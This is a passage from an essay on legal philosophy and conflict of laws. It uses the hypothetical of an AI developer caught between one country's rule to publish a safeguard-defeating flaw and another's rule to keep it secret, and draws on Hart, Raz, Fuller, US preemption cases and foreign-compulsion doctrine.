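None of these replies answers the shorter argument, because the developer's act still seems both required and forbidden. The best answer comes from the philosophy of law.

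### Duties under two legal systems

According to Hart, officials in a legal system share a practice for identifying law, which he called the rule of recognition. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains that this practice usually ranks the sources of law, so that a statute prevails over judge-made common law. American federal and state law share such a ranking, but the laws of two independent countries may not.

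Officials in the first country recognise the publication rule and those in the second recognise the secrecy rule, so the developer has a duty to publish under the first country's law and a duty not to publish under the second's. These two statements do not contradict each other. The principle that no act is both required and forbidden can still hold within each country's law.

Raz showed how people can make such statements without endorsing the law they describe. A Catholic who is an expert on Jewish religious law can tell a Jewish friend what he must do, and be right, without accepting that law. A lawyer can likewise tell the developer what each country requires without saying what the developer should do in the end.

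The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen only partly supports this view. He held that a legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorises it, which suggests that duties depend on a particular system. But in his best-known work he argued that national and international law form a single system and that two contradictory rules cannot both be valid.

*H. Hart's Criticism of H. Kelsen's Doctrine of Unity, Consistency and Autonomy of Law* (Kasatkin, 2025) reconstructs Hart's reply to Kelsen, who thought that international law unites national systems because it determines which of them are valid. Hart imagined the British Parliament passing an act in 1970 that declared Soviet laws valid. The act would not make British and Soviet law one system, because Soviet officials did not rely on Parliament's authority when they recognised their own laws. Hart's test is which law officials actually recognise,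 and by that test the developer faces two systems.

Kelsen avoided a contradiction another way, by treating legal norms as instructions to officials to impose sanctions, as *Validity and Legal Conflicts* explains. Officials in the first country must fine a developer that does not publish, and officials in the second must fine one that does. Both groups can follow their instructions, so the conflict disappears, but only because the analysis leaves out the developer's need to know what to do. Kelsen later changed his mind about conflicts, and *Between holism and realism* distinguishes two versions of his theory.

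Hart and Raz's approach seems right as an account of legal duty. It explains how both rules can be valid without assuming a flaw in either country's law. But it gives the developer no way to choose between them. Each government expects the developer to treat its rule as final, and the developer cannot do that for both.

### Fuller on contradictory and impossible laws

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that rules had to meet certain standards to count as law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he listed eight ways a law-maker can fail, including keeping the rules secret, contradicting them and demanding the impossible. In one of his examples, one law requires car owners to fit new licence plates on 1 January and another makes it a crime to do any work that day. Fuller thought such laws fail in practice because nobody can use them as a guide, even though ordering people to do something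 and then punishing them for it doesn't violate formal logic.

If one legislature had passed both disclosure rules, it would have failed in this way. The answer is less clear with two legislatures, because each country has published a clear rule that developers can obey on its own, so neither has failed when judged separately. Fuller also accepted that many legal systems can exist side by side, including the internal rules of clubs and universities.

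Fuller's standards exist partly for the benefit of people who must live under the rules, and a developer given contradictory orders is no better off when they come from two governments instead of one. Waldron (2010), in *Legal Pluralism and the Contrast Between Hart's Jurisprudence and Fuller's*, argues that these standards may therefore favour a single legal system over several, although most theorists assume that Fuller would welcome legal pluralism.

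A reasonable extension of Fuller's view would criticise a legislature that knows about another country's rule and makes no allowance for it. The two countries could have allowed confidential reports to regulators, for example. This criticism is strongest when a law covers conduct abroad, because the legislature should expect other laws to apply there.

A conflict between the two rules would not make either one void. Fuller thought that a system fails to be law only if it fails totally on one of his eight requirements, and he treated smaller failures as matters of degree. A conflict that arises only when a patch takes longer than three days is a small failure.

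### Legal duty, liability and moral duty

A larger expected fine does not show that a rule imposes a stronger duty, although a company's lawyers may answer the question "Are we bound?" by estimating the fines. Suppose one country requires a developer to publish and another requires secrecy. The first country fines developers $10 million for failing to publish, but the developer thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone will discover its silence, so the expected fine is $2 million. The second country would certainly notice publication and would fine the developer $40 million. Staying silent is therefore $38 million cheaper.

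According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin came close to equating duty with liability. He thought that having a legal duty meant being subject to a sovereign's command backed by a risk of punishment, however small. On this view the developer has both duties, since it risks a fine whichever rule it follows.

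Hart objected that sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist. The penalty clause of California's SB 53 does not cover smaller developers, so Austin would have to say that they have no duty to publish their basic reports unless some other penalty applies. That is hard to believe, because the statute tells them to publish. An English judge made a related point in 1984 when he said that nobody can buy the right to disobey the law by paying a penalty.

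A firm can also be bound by a rule but face a reduced penalty, or none, for breaking it. A regulator might accept that a developer broke a valid rule but decide not to fine it, because even a careful developer could not have done better.

Whether the developer has a moral duty to obey is a separate question. Some philosophers believe that people have legal duties they have no moral duty to perform, even in a reasonably just country. If they are right, the developer could have two legal duties and risk two fines, yet have only one moral duty to obey, or no moral duty that comes from the law.

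### Which regulator the developer should obey

To compare theories of the duty to obey, suppose the developer has its head office, staff and computers in the first country and earns a tenth of its revenue in the second.

Socrates argued that by living in Athens for so long he had agreed to obey its laws, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts. David Hume replied that staying is weak evidence of consent when leaving is so hard. He compared a citizen to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, whose only alternative to obeying the captain is to jump into a stormy sea.

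The theory of tacit consent fits companies better than citizens. A developer enters a foreign market deliberately, usually after paying lawyers to explain the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives four conditions that the philosopher A. John Simmons sets for tacit consent. Everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, giving it must not be difficult, and the consequences of refusing must not be too severe. Entering a market can meet all four conditions, and registering with a regulator meets the first two more clearly.

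In this case the developer's consent is no reason to favour either country, because it chose to do business in both, like a person who has made two conflicting promises. But it may have consented to more in one country than in the other. A company that agrees to follow the second country's rules on sales there has not obviously agreed to let that country control what it publishes at home.

The **fair play** theory holds that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of the effort. Robert Nozick objected with the example of a neighbourhood whose residents take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker. A resident who has only overheard the broadcasts does not seem to owe a day of broadcasting. Simmons therefore distinguishes accepting a benefit from receiving it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* gives an example of acceptance, in which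 someone goes out of his way to fetch water from a public well.

The developer has accepted much more from the first country, including its courts, power supply and trained workers, so fair play favours publication. But the narrower disclosure scheme may matter more than the country as a whole. If other developers have kept flaws secret under the second country's rule, and this developer has used the extra time to protect its own systems, it would be acting unfairly if it published as soon as secrecy became inconvenient.

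On Raz's service conception, an authority is normally legitimate if its subjects would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgment. This favours the regulator that knows most about the particular risk, wherever the developer has its offices.

This case depends mainly on whether criminals already know the prompt. If they do, publishing it reveals little to them and lets people who run the model take precautions. If they don't, publishing it could give anyone with a downloaded copy a way to do harm, and honest users' precautions would not protect the public from criminals' copies. A country whose intelligence services can find out whether criminals know the prompt has the better claim to be obeyed on this point.

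Raz's test compares each regulator with the developer's own judgment, so two regulators can pass it and still disagree. Suppose that the developer judges such questions correctly 60 percent of the time, the first country's regulator 70 percent and the second's 80 percent. Taken separately, both regulators deserve to be followed. Now suppose that they disagree. If publication and secrecy were equally likely to be right beforehand, and the regulators make their mistakes independently, the chance that the second regulator is right is:

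(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63 percent

The first regulator's chance of being right falls to 37 percent, well below the developer's 60 percent. The second regulator is now only slightly more reliable than the developer. Conflict between experts is evidence that one of them is wrong, so on Raz's theory it weakens at least one regulator's claim to obedience when both demand it.

Critics object that this theory overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Under the theory, a foreign agency with excellent scientists could have authority over a company that has never dealt with it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might supply the bond. The objection seems less serious for a company than for a citizen, who has a stronger interest in governing herself.

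A general duty to support just institutions would not settle the choice either, because both of the developer's regulators may be just. Simmons points out that such a duty does not determine which institution to support, just as a duty to help others does not require anyone to join Amnesty International in particular.

According to Cochran's *Book Review of Authorities* (2017), Nicole Roughan accepts in her book *Authorities* that more than one legal authority can legitimately bind the same people. She makes their legitimacy depend partly on how they treat one another. A regulator that refused even to discuss the conflict would then have a weaker claim to obedience. *Authorities*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, expresses doubt that Roughan's idea of "relative authority" fully succeeds. But the idea captures something that consent and fair play miss, since the two governments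 are better placed than the developer to remove the conflict.

### Did the developer make its own dilemma?

When a company complains of conflicting rules, governments can reply that it chose to enter both markets and may leave either. The philosophical version of this reply goes back to Thomas Aquinas. He and, much later, Alan Donagan allowed that people who do wrong can end up with obligations they cannot all meet, for instance by making two promises they know they cannot both keep. Donagan did not think this revealed a fault in morality, because morality forbids making the second promise.

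The comparison depends on what the developer knew, because doing business in two countries is not wrong in itself. If both rules were in force when it released the weights, it should have noticed that any serious flaw needing more than three days to fix would put it in this position. Releasing the weights anyway was at least careless. If the second country passed its rule a month after the release, the developer made no such mistake.

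Thomas Hill objects that morality must guide what people do now, however they got into trouble. He is plainly right about the decision the developer faces on 1 March, because blaming the developer for the release doesn't settle whether it should publish. Its earlier carelessness matters more to what it owes people afterwards.

Before a developer makes a model's weights public, its freedom to stay out of a country helps to show that it accepted that country's rules. After release, the option to leave would help the developer only if leaving ended its duty, and under these two rules it does not. In this respect the developer has less freedom than Hume's passenger, who could escape the captain's orders by jumping overboard.

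The reply is weaker still if the developer never entered the second country. Suppose it sold its model only in the first country, but people in the second downloaded the weights from a public website, and the second country applies its secrecy rule to every model in use there. The developer could have avoided the rule only by keeping the weights private everywhere, which is a much greater sacrifice than giving up one market.

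A country needs some claim over a foreign developer before it can treat the developer's conduct as consent to its law. A government might argue that anyone who releases weights accepts the law of every place the weights reach, but Lea Brilmayer's objection to tacit consent applies. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. If a window washer swings in and proposes the same meeting, their silence is not agreement, because he had no authority to ask. Protecting its people from a biological weapon may well give a country a claim over the developer, but that claim would rest on the danger, whether or not the developer had consented.

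### What remains of the broken duty

Some philosophers take guilt as evidence that two conflicting duties can both bind. They argue that someone facing a terrible choice will properly feel guilty whatever she does, so she must have done wrong either way. Opponents reply that it would be enough for her to feel regret, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong.

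A developer can explain why it broke a rule and compensate people without this proving that it did wrong. W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down. The developer may therefore owe something under the rule it breaks, even if that rule was not binding in the end, provided that people had good reason to rely on it.

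What the developer owes depends on the purpose of the rule. The publication rule exists so that people running the model can protect themselves. If the developer stays silent, it should tell the first country's regulator that it will miss a legal deadline and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the flaw. It should publish the full description on 31 March, because a late warning is still useful to anyone who has not installed the patch. If someone suffers a loss before then that a timely warning would have prevented, the developer has a strong reason to compensate them.

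The secrecy rule exists to keep the flaw from criminals, and the developer cannot take back a description once it has published one. If it publishes on 4 March, it should first tell the second country that it intends to break the rule, without describing the flaw, so that police and health authorities there can prepare. The developer should also put more engineers on the patch, help people install it and watch for attempts to use the prompt. If those efforts bring the patch forward from 31 March to 14 March, they remove 17 of the 27 days of danger that the secrecy rule was meant to prevent.

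## How law settles conflicting duties

When a firm faces two conflicting rules, a court's response depends mainly on whether a higher law ranks them. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so an American court can cancel the state duty. No higher law ranks the statutes of two independent countries, so both duties usually survive, and the firm has to hope that a court will excuse it for breaking one or reduce the penalty.

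### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause makes the US Constitution, treaties and federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land". A state law that conflicts with them has no effect, so the firm only has to follow the federal rule.

Congress can say outright which state laws it is displacing, which lawyers call express preemption. Bullock gives the example of medical devices, for which states may not set requirements that differ from the federal ones. The narrower Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but states kept their rules on damaged luggage and airport zoning. Courts can also infer that Congress meant to take over a whole field, as they did with the construction and operation of nuclear power plants. Otherwise, they ask whether it is impossible to obey both laws, or whether the state law obstructs what Congress was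 trying to achieve.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963) gives the usual test for whether it is impossible to comply with two laws at once. California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil, because fruit picked too early turns rubbery instead of ripening. Federal orders for South Florida based maturity on picking date, size and weight, not oil content. California rejected some Florida avocados that met the federal standard, and the growers sued. The Court rejected their argument that federal law preempted California's rule, because they could have satisfied both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. The Court explained that compliance with both would have been impossible if the federal orders had forbidden avocados with more than 7 percent oil.

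The Court also held that federal approval does not by itself protect a product from stricter state rules, but that a state may not completely exclude federally licensed commerce. If Congress ever licensed AI models, a state could probably still demand extra safeguards but not ban a licensed model outright. The FRONTIER Act would license the private bodies that assess developers, not the models, so this limit would be of little use to a developer under that bill.

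### Three drug labels

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A jury found the label's warning inadequate and set her damages at $7.4 million. The manufacturer argued that it could not have changed the label because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it.

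In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict, 6 to 3. An FDA regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning before getting approval. The FDA could have rejected the change later, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that it would have.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took a generic stomach drug for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. They too sued over the warnings, but a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version, and its manufacturer may not strengthen the warning on its own. The companies could have asked the FDA to help change the brand-name label, but the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) held that this possibility did not save the women's claims. The test is what a firm can do independently, so a duty it can meet only with an agency's permission counts as impossible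 to meet. Under *Wyeth*, the two women could have pursued their claims against the brand-name manufacturer if their pharmacists had dispensed its drug.

These cases would matter to any federal system for approving AI safeguards. Suppose a state requires developers to fix a known flaw within a week, and a federal regulator has already approved the model's safeguards. If the developer may install the fix and notify the regulator afterwards, it is in Wyeth's position and must meet the state's deadline. If it needs approval first, it is in PLIVA's position and the deadline has no effect. Congress could therefore override many state safety rules, perhaps without intending to, through a single provision requiring approval before updates.

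The third case dealt with leaving the market. Karen Bartlett took generic sulindac for shoulder pain and had a rare reaction that destroyed or left open wounds on about 60 percent of her skin. She is now nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million. The manufacturer could not change the drug's composition or label, but an appeals court pointed out that it could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling sulindac.

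In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, 5 to 4, the argument that a firm can satisfy both duties by not selling its product, and Bartlett lost the award. A firm can nearly always stop selling, so under that argument impossibility preemption would almost never apply. Even the grower whose avocados had 7 percent oil could have complied by staying out of California. The majority made an exception for the rare law that requires a firm to withdraw its product.

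Justice Breyer replied in dissent that compliance was not literally impossible, since the company could leave the state or pay the damages. He is right under the strict definition of a true conflict, which excludes cases where a firm can lawfully leave the market. But the majority had a practical reason to assume that the firm would stay, because otherwise any state could keep out a product that Congress had decided to allow. Breyer would have dealt with that danger by asking whether driving the drug out of the state would obstruct Congress's aims, and he noted that Congress was less likely to have wanted a medically valuable drug driven out. His approach fits the problem better, though it gives firms less certainty.

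### Obstacles, and why an executive order is not enough

The Phenergan manufacturer also argued that a jury's verdict interfered with the FDA's expert judgment. It relied on the preamble to a 2006 regulation, in which the FDA described its labelling standards as both a floor and a ceiling.

The Court gave this no weight because Congress had not authorised the FDA to preempt state law directly, and the agency had reversed its long-standing view without inviting comments on the question or giving a reasoned explanation. Congress had also known for 70 years that injured patients were suing under state law and had never stopped them.

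The Court contrasted this with *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Department of Transportation had deliberately let car makers choose among airbags and other restraints so that several technologies could develop. A state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan, even though a car maker could have obeyed it without breaking any federal rule. Justice Thomas, concurring in *Wyeth*, objected to this kind of preemption because it lets judges strike down state laws based on goals that are not in the statute.

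The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders among the laws that override state law. A president can give an order the force of law by using power that Congress has delegated, but Executive Order 14365 mostly tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Those laws therefore remain in force unless a court or Congress displaces them. According to Broadband Breakfast, the main attempts at preemption for a year were that order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which is a statute. A court would probably judge the FTC's statement as it judged the FDA's preamble, by how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is, though the FTC did at least invite comments.

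The Supremacy Clause does not rank one state's law above another's. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck crossing both states would have had to change its mudguards on the way. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule because it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. Contradictory AI rules in two states would probably lead to the same kind of case, and the more unusual rule would be at greater risk of being struck down.

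### When no higher law ranks the two rules

During the Second World War the US government seized assets worth more than $100 million that it believed belonged to the German chemical company I.G. Farben. A Swiss holding company sued to recover them. The government suspected the holding company was a front and asked for the records of its Swiss bank, but Swiss law made disclosing them a crime.

The trial court ordered the company to produce the records anyway. Over several years the company obtained waivers from the bank's customers and permission from the Swiss government, and gathered more than 190,000 documents. It also proposed that a neutral expert read the files and identify the relevant ones without breaking Swiss secrecy. The court refused to consider the plan and dismissed the suit because the company had not produced all the records.

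In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a Swiss company to produce records protected by Swiss secrecy law, but it reversed the dismissal of the company's suit for failing to comply. Excusing the company at the outset would have encouraged others to hide assets behind foreign secrecy laws, and a Swiss company was well placed to ask its own government for an exemption. Dismissal was too harsh because the company had been unable to comply and had not acted in bad faith. The government remained free to prove that the company had deliberately arranged its affairs to take advantage of Swiss secrecy, which could have justified dismissal. The company might also lose at trial without the records.

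Later courts have followed much the same approach. In 1980 a French-made light aircraft crashed in Iowa, and the injured pilot and passenger sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state. The makers argued that a French law forbade them to send documents to a foreign court except through an international treaty. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that American judges could order the makers to produce documents despite the French law. Judges should still consider comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws and interests. They weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's interests would suffer more.

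A foreign law that merely permits what American law forbids gives a firm much less protection. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict the insurance available to Americans. The reinsurers replied that their conduct was lawful in Britain. Five justices saw no conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries. Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, would have given weight to Britain's interest in regulating its own market. On the majority's view, a developer whose home country allows it to release a model without an audit cannot use that permission as a defense in a country that requires one.

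A firm has a stronger case if a foreign government ordered the conduct, and a court may then excuse the firm altogether under the defence of foreign compulsion. A federal court in Delaware accepted the defence in 1970 for oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner because Venezuela had forbidden them to. Courts generally look for a real command, a serious penalty for disobedience, and conduct mainly inside the country that gave the command.

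The firm also has to prove what the foreign law requires. Chinese vitamin C makers told an American court that China had required them to coordinate their export prices, and China's government supported them. They still lost at trial, and the court ordered them to pay about $147 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but need not accept it. In 2021, after 16 years of litigation, an appeals court re-examined Chinese law, agreed that it had required the price-fixing, and ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity.

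### Laws designed to create a conflict

Some countries deliberately create a true conflict to protect their firms from foreign law. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European firms from complying with certain American sanctions, including those on Iran. Without the statute, a German firm that dropped its Iranian customers to comply with those sanctions would break no European rule.

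When the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's German branch without giving a reason. German law normally allows such a cancellation. But Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, which gave Telekom an obvious motive to comply with the sanctions. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applies even if no American official has ordered the firm to do anything. If the evidence suggests that a firm was complying with the sanctions, the firm has to prove that it had another reason.

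The court then softened the rule by holding that a national court should not restore the contract if doing so would cost the firm disproportionately, for instance through American penalties. In judging this, the national court should consider whether the firm asked the European Commission for an exemption, which the statute allows when obeying it would seriously damage the firm. Telekom had not asked for one. As in the Swiss case, a firm's treatment depends partly on whether it sought permission before breaking the rule.

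Blocking laws give a government some leverage, but less than it might expect. American judges often ask whether the foreign government prosecutes people under such a law. The best-known conviction under France's blocking law, in 2007, brought a fine of €10,000, which is unlikely to persuade an American judge that a large company risks serious punishment in France.

AI developers are more likely to face this problem over personal data. Suppose American investigators obtain a warrant for a Munich user's conversations with a chatbot. Under the CLOUD Act, the developer must hand them over even if it stores them in Germany. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a foreign order enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A serious breach of the regulation's rules on sending data abroad can bring a fine of up to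 €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The two laws do not always conflict. Article 48 still permits transfers on other legal grounds, including a narrow exception for important reasons of public interest recognised by European or national law. That exception may apply if the conversations concern a planned attack on a German hospital. It probably won't apply to an American tax fraud, in which case the investigators would have to ask Germany for the data under a treaty, which often takes months.

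The CLOUD Act also lets a provider ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand because of foreign law. This procedure covers only the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia, and only customers who are not Americans and live outside the United States. The EU opened negotiations for an agreement in 2019. A provider that can't use the procedure has to rely on comity, and the outcome under the *Aérospatiale* factors is uncertain.

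### Preventing the conflict

Governments can avoid most of this by deciding in advance how their rules fit together.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Effect on the firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed compliance | One government, acting alone | Obeying another government's rule satisfies its own | The other government may weaken its rule |
| Mutual recognition | Both governments | Approval in either place counts in both | Firms may seek approval in the more lenient place |
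| Shared incident report | Every government that receives it | One filing meets several duties | A leak from any recipient affects all of them |
| Exception for conflicting law | One government, acting alone | Its duty gives way | Another government can trigger the exception by passing a secrecy law |
| Lead regulator | Every government involved | One authority handles the case | Somebody has to settle disagreements among the others |

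California, New York and Illinois have chosen deemed compliance, but only for federal rules. A developer that reports an incident to the EU's AI Office still has to report it to each state whose law covers it. The states could also accept foreign reports, but they would first have to reconcile their definitions, such as those covering stolen model weights.

Mutual recognition works best when both sides trust each other's inspectors. The FDA and European medicines authorities accept each other's inspections of drug factories, after several years of checking how the other side worked. AI regulators have barely begun to inspect anyone, so it would be premature for them to accept one another's judgments about whether a model is safe. They could more easily start with audits of plain facts, such as whether a developer stored its weights securely.

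A shared report would bring a benefit sooner, and a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks offers a model. The law excuses a company from reporting to the federal cybersecurity agency if the company must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. A shared report for AI would have to meet the shortest deadline and the strictest confidentiality rule among its recipients. Otherwise, one state's public records law could expose a flaw that another state had promised to keep secret.

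Savings clauses stop a federal statute from displacing more state law than Congress intended, but they don't make the remaining rules compatible. The airbag statute in *Geier* had a savings clause for state lawsuits, and the Supreme Court still found a conflict. A clause that makes one duty yield to another is more useful to a firm with contradictory orders. California's SB 53, for example, lets a developer redact its published documents to protect public safety or to comply with federal or state law, though the clause doesn't mention foreign law.

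The European code likewise lets developers publish summaries without the details that would undermine their safeguards, while the AI Office receives the full version. Confidential reporting like this is the simplest way to protect a firm from being required both to publish and to conceal the same information.

The EU's data protection rules show how a lead regulator works. Ireland's authority is the lead regulator for many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other national authorities objected, a joint European board ruled on the dispute in 2021, and the fine rose to €225 million. This worked because the board's decisions bound all the national authorities. Regulators in Washington and Brussels have no such board, so a lead regulator between them could coordinate an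 investigation but not impose a decision on the others.

### Publish or conceal under one constitution

In the earlier example, a developer discovers on 1 March a prompt that defeats its released model's safeguards. Suppose an American state requires it to publish the flaw by 4 March, but a federal statute requires it to keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready on 31 March.

The developer should go to the federal regulator first, on 1 March, because the secrecy rule may forbid it to explain the problem to anyone else. It should ask whether the rule covers this flaw, and whether the developer may describe the flaw in confidence to the state's attorney general and a judge. On 2 March it should ask the attorney general to accept a confidential notice, or to promise not to enforce the deadline until the patch is out. Colorado's attorney general made a similar promise when xAI sued over the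 state's AI act. If the attorney general refuses, the developer should ask a federal court on 3 March to block enforcement temporarily, and should file the details under seal.

The developer would probably win. The state might argue that the developer could have sought federal permission to publish, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *PLIVA*. The state might also argue that the developer could have chosen not to offer the model there, but the Court rejected that argument in *Bartlett*. The developer would lose if the federal rule allowed it to warn users first and justify the warning later, as the maker of Phenergan could.

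If the court agrees with the developer, the developer has no duty to publish by 4 March and owes no fine for not publishing. That ruling would resolve the developer's conflict but would not decide which rule was wiser. If the federal statute had required publication and the state law had required secrecy, the developer would have had to publish, however dangerous that was.

### Publish or conceal between two countries

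Now suppose that two independent countries made the rules, and that the developer has its head office in the country that requires publication. No court can cancel either duty for both countries, so the developer has to seek permission from each. It has three days, and the order of its requests matters:

1. On 1 March, it should ask the country that requires secrecy for permission to describe the flaw confidentially to the other country's regulator. This comes first because a disclosure cannot be undone.
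2. The same day, it should tell the regulator at home that a foreign law prevents it from publishing a serious flaw, without describing the flaw. It should ask the regulator to accept a confidential report, or to extend the deadline to 31 March.
3. On 2 March, it should ask the two governments to speak directly. If neither trusts the other with the details, it can propose a neutral expert, as the Swiss company did, who would read the description and tell the home regulator only what precautions users need to take.
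4. On 3 March, if it still has no answer, it should ask a court at home to suspend the deadline.

A court that follows the American approach can order the developer to publish and consider the foreign law only when it sets the penalty. The developer's best evidence of good faith would then be its written requests and the replies to them. Its claim of good faith would be much weaker if it had put its security team in the country that requires secrecy so that it would have an excuse not to publish.

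If every request fails, publishing gives the developer the stronger compulsion defence. It can tell the foreign court that its home government ordered it to publish, on that government's own territory. Its defence at home would be weaker if it stayed silent, because it would be relying on a foreign order about what it may publish outside the foreign country. Silence may still be safer if criminals have not found the prompt, but a developer that stays silent for that reason should expect a fine at home and should ask the court to reduce it.
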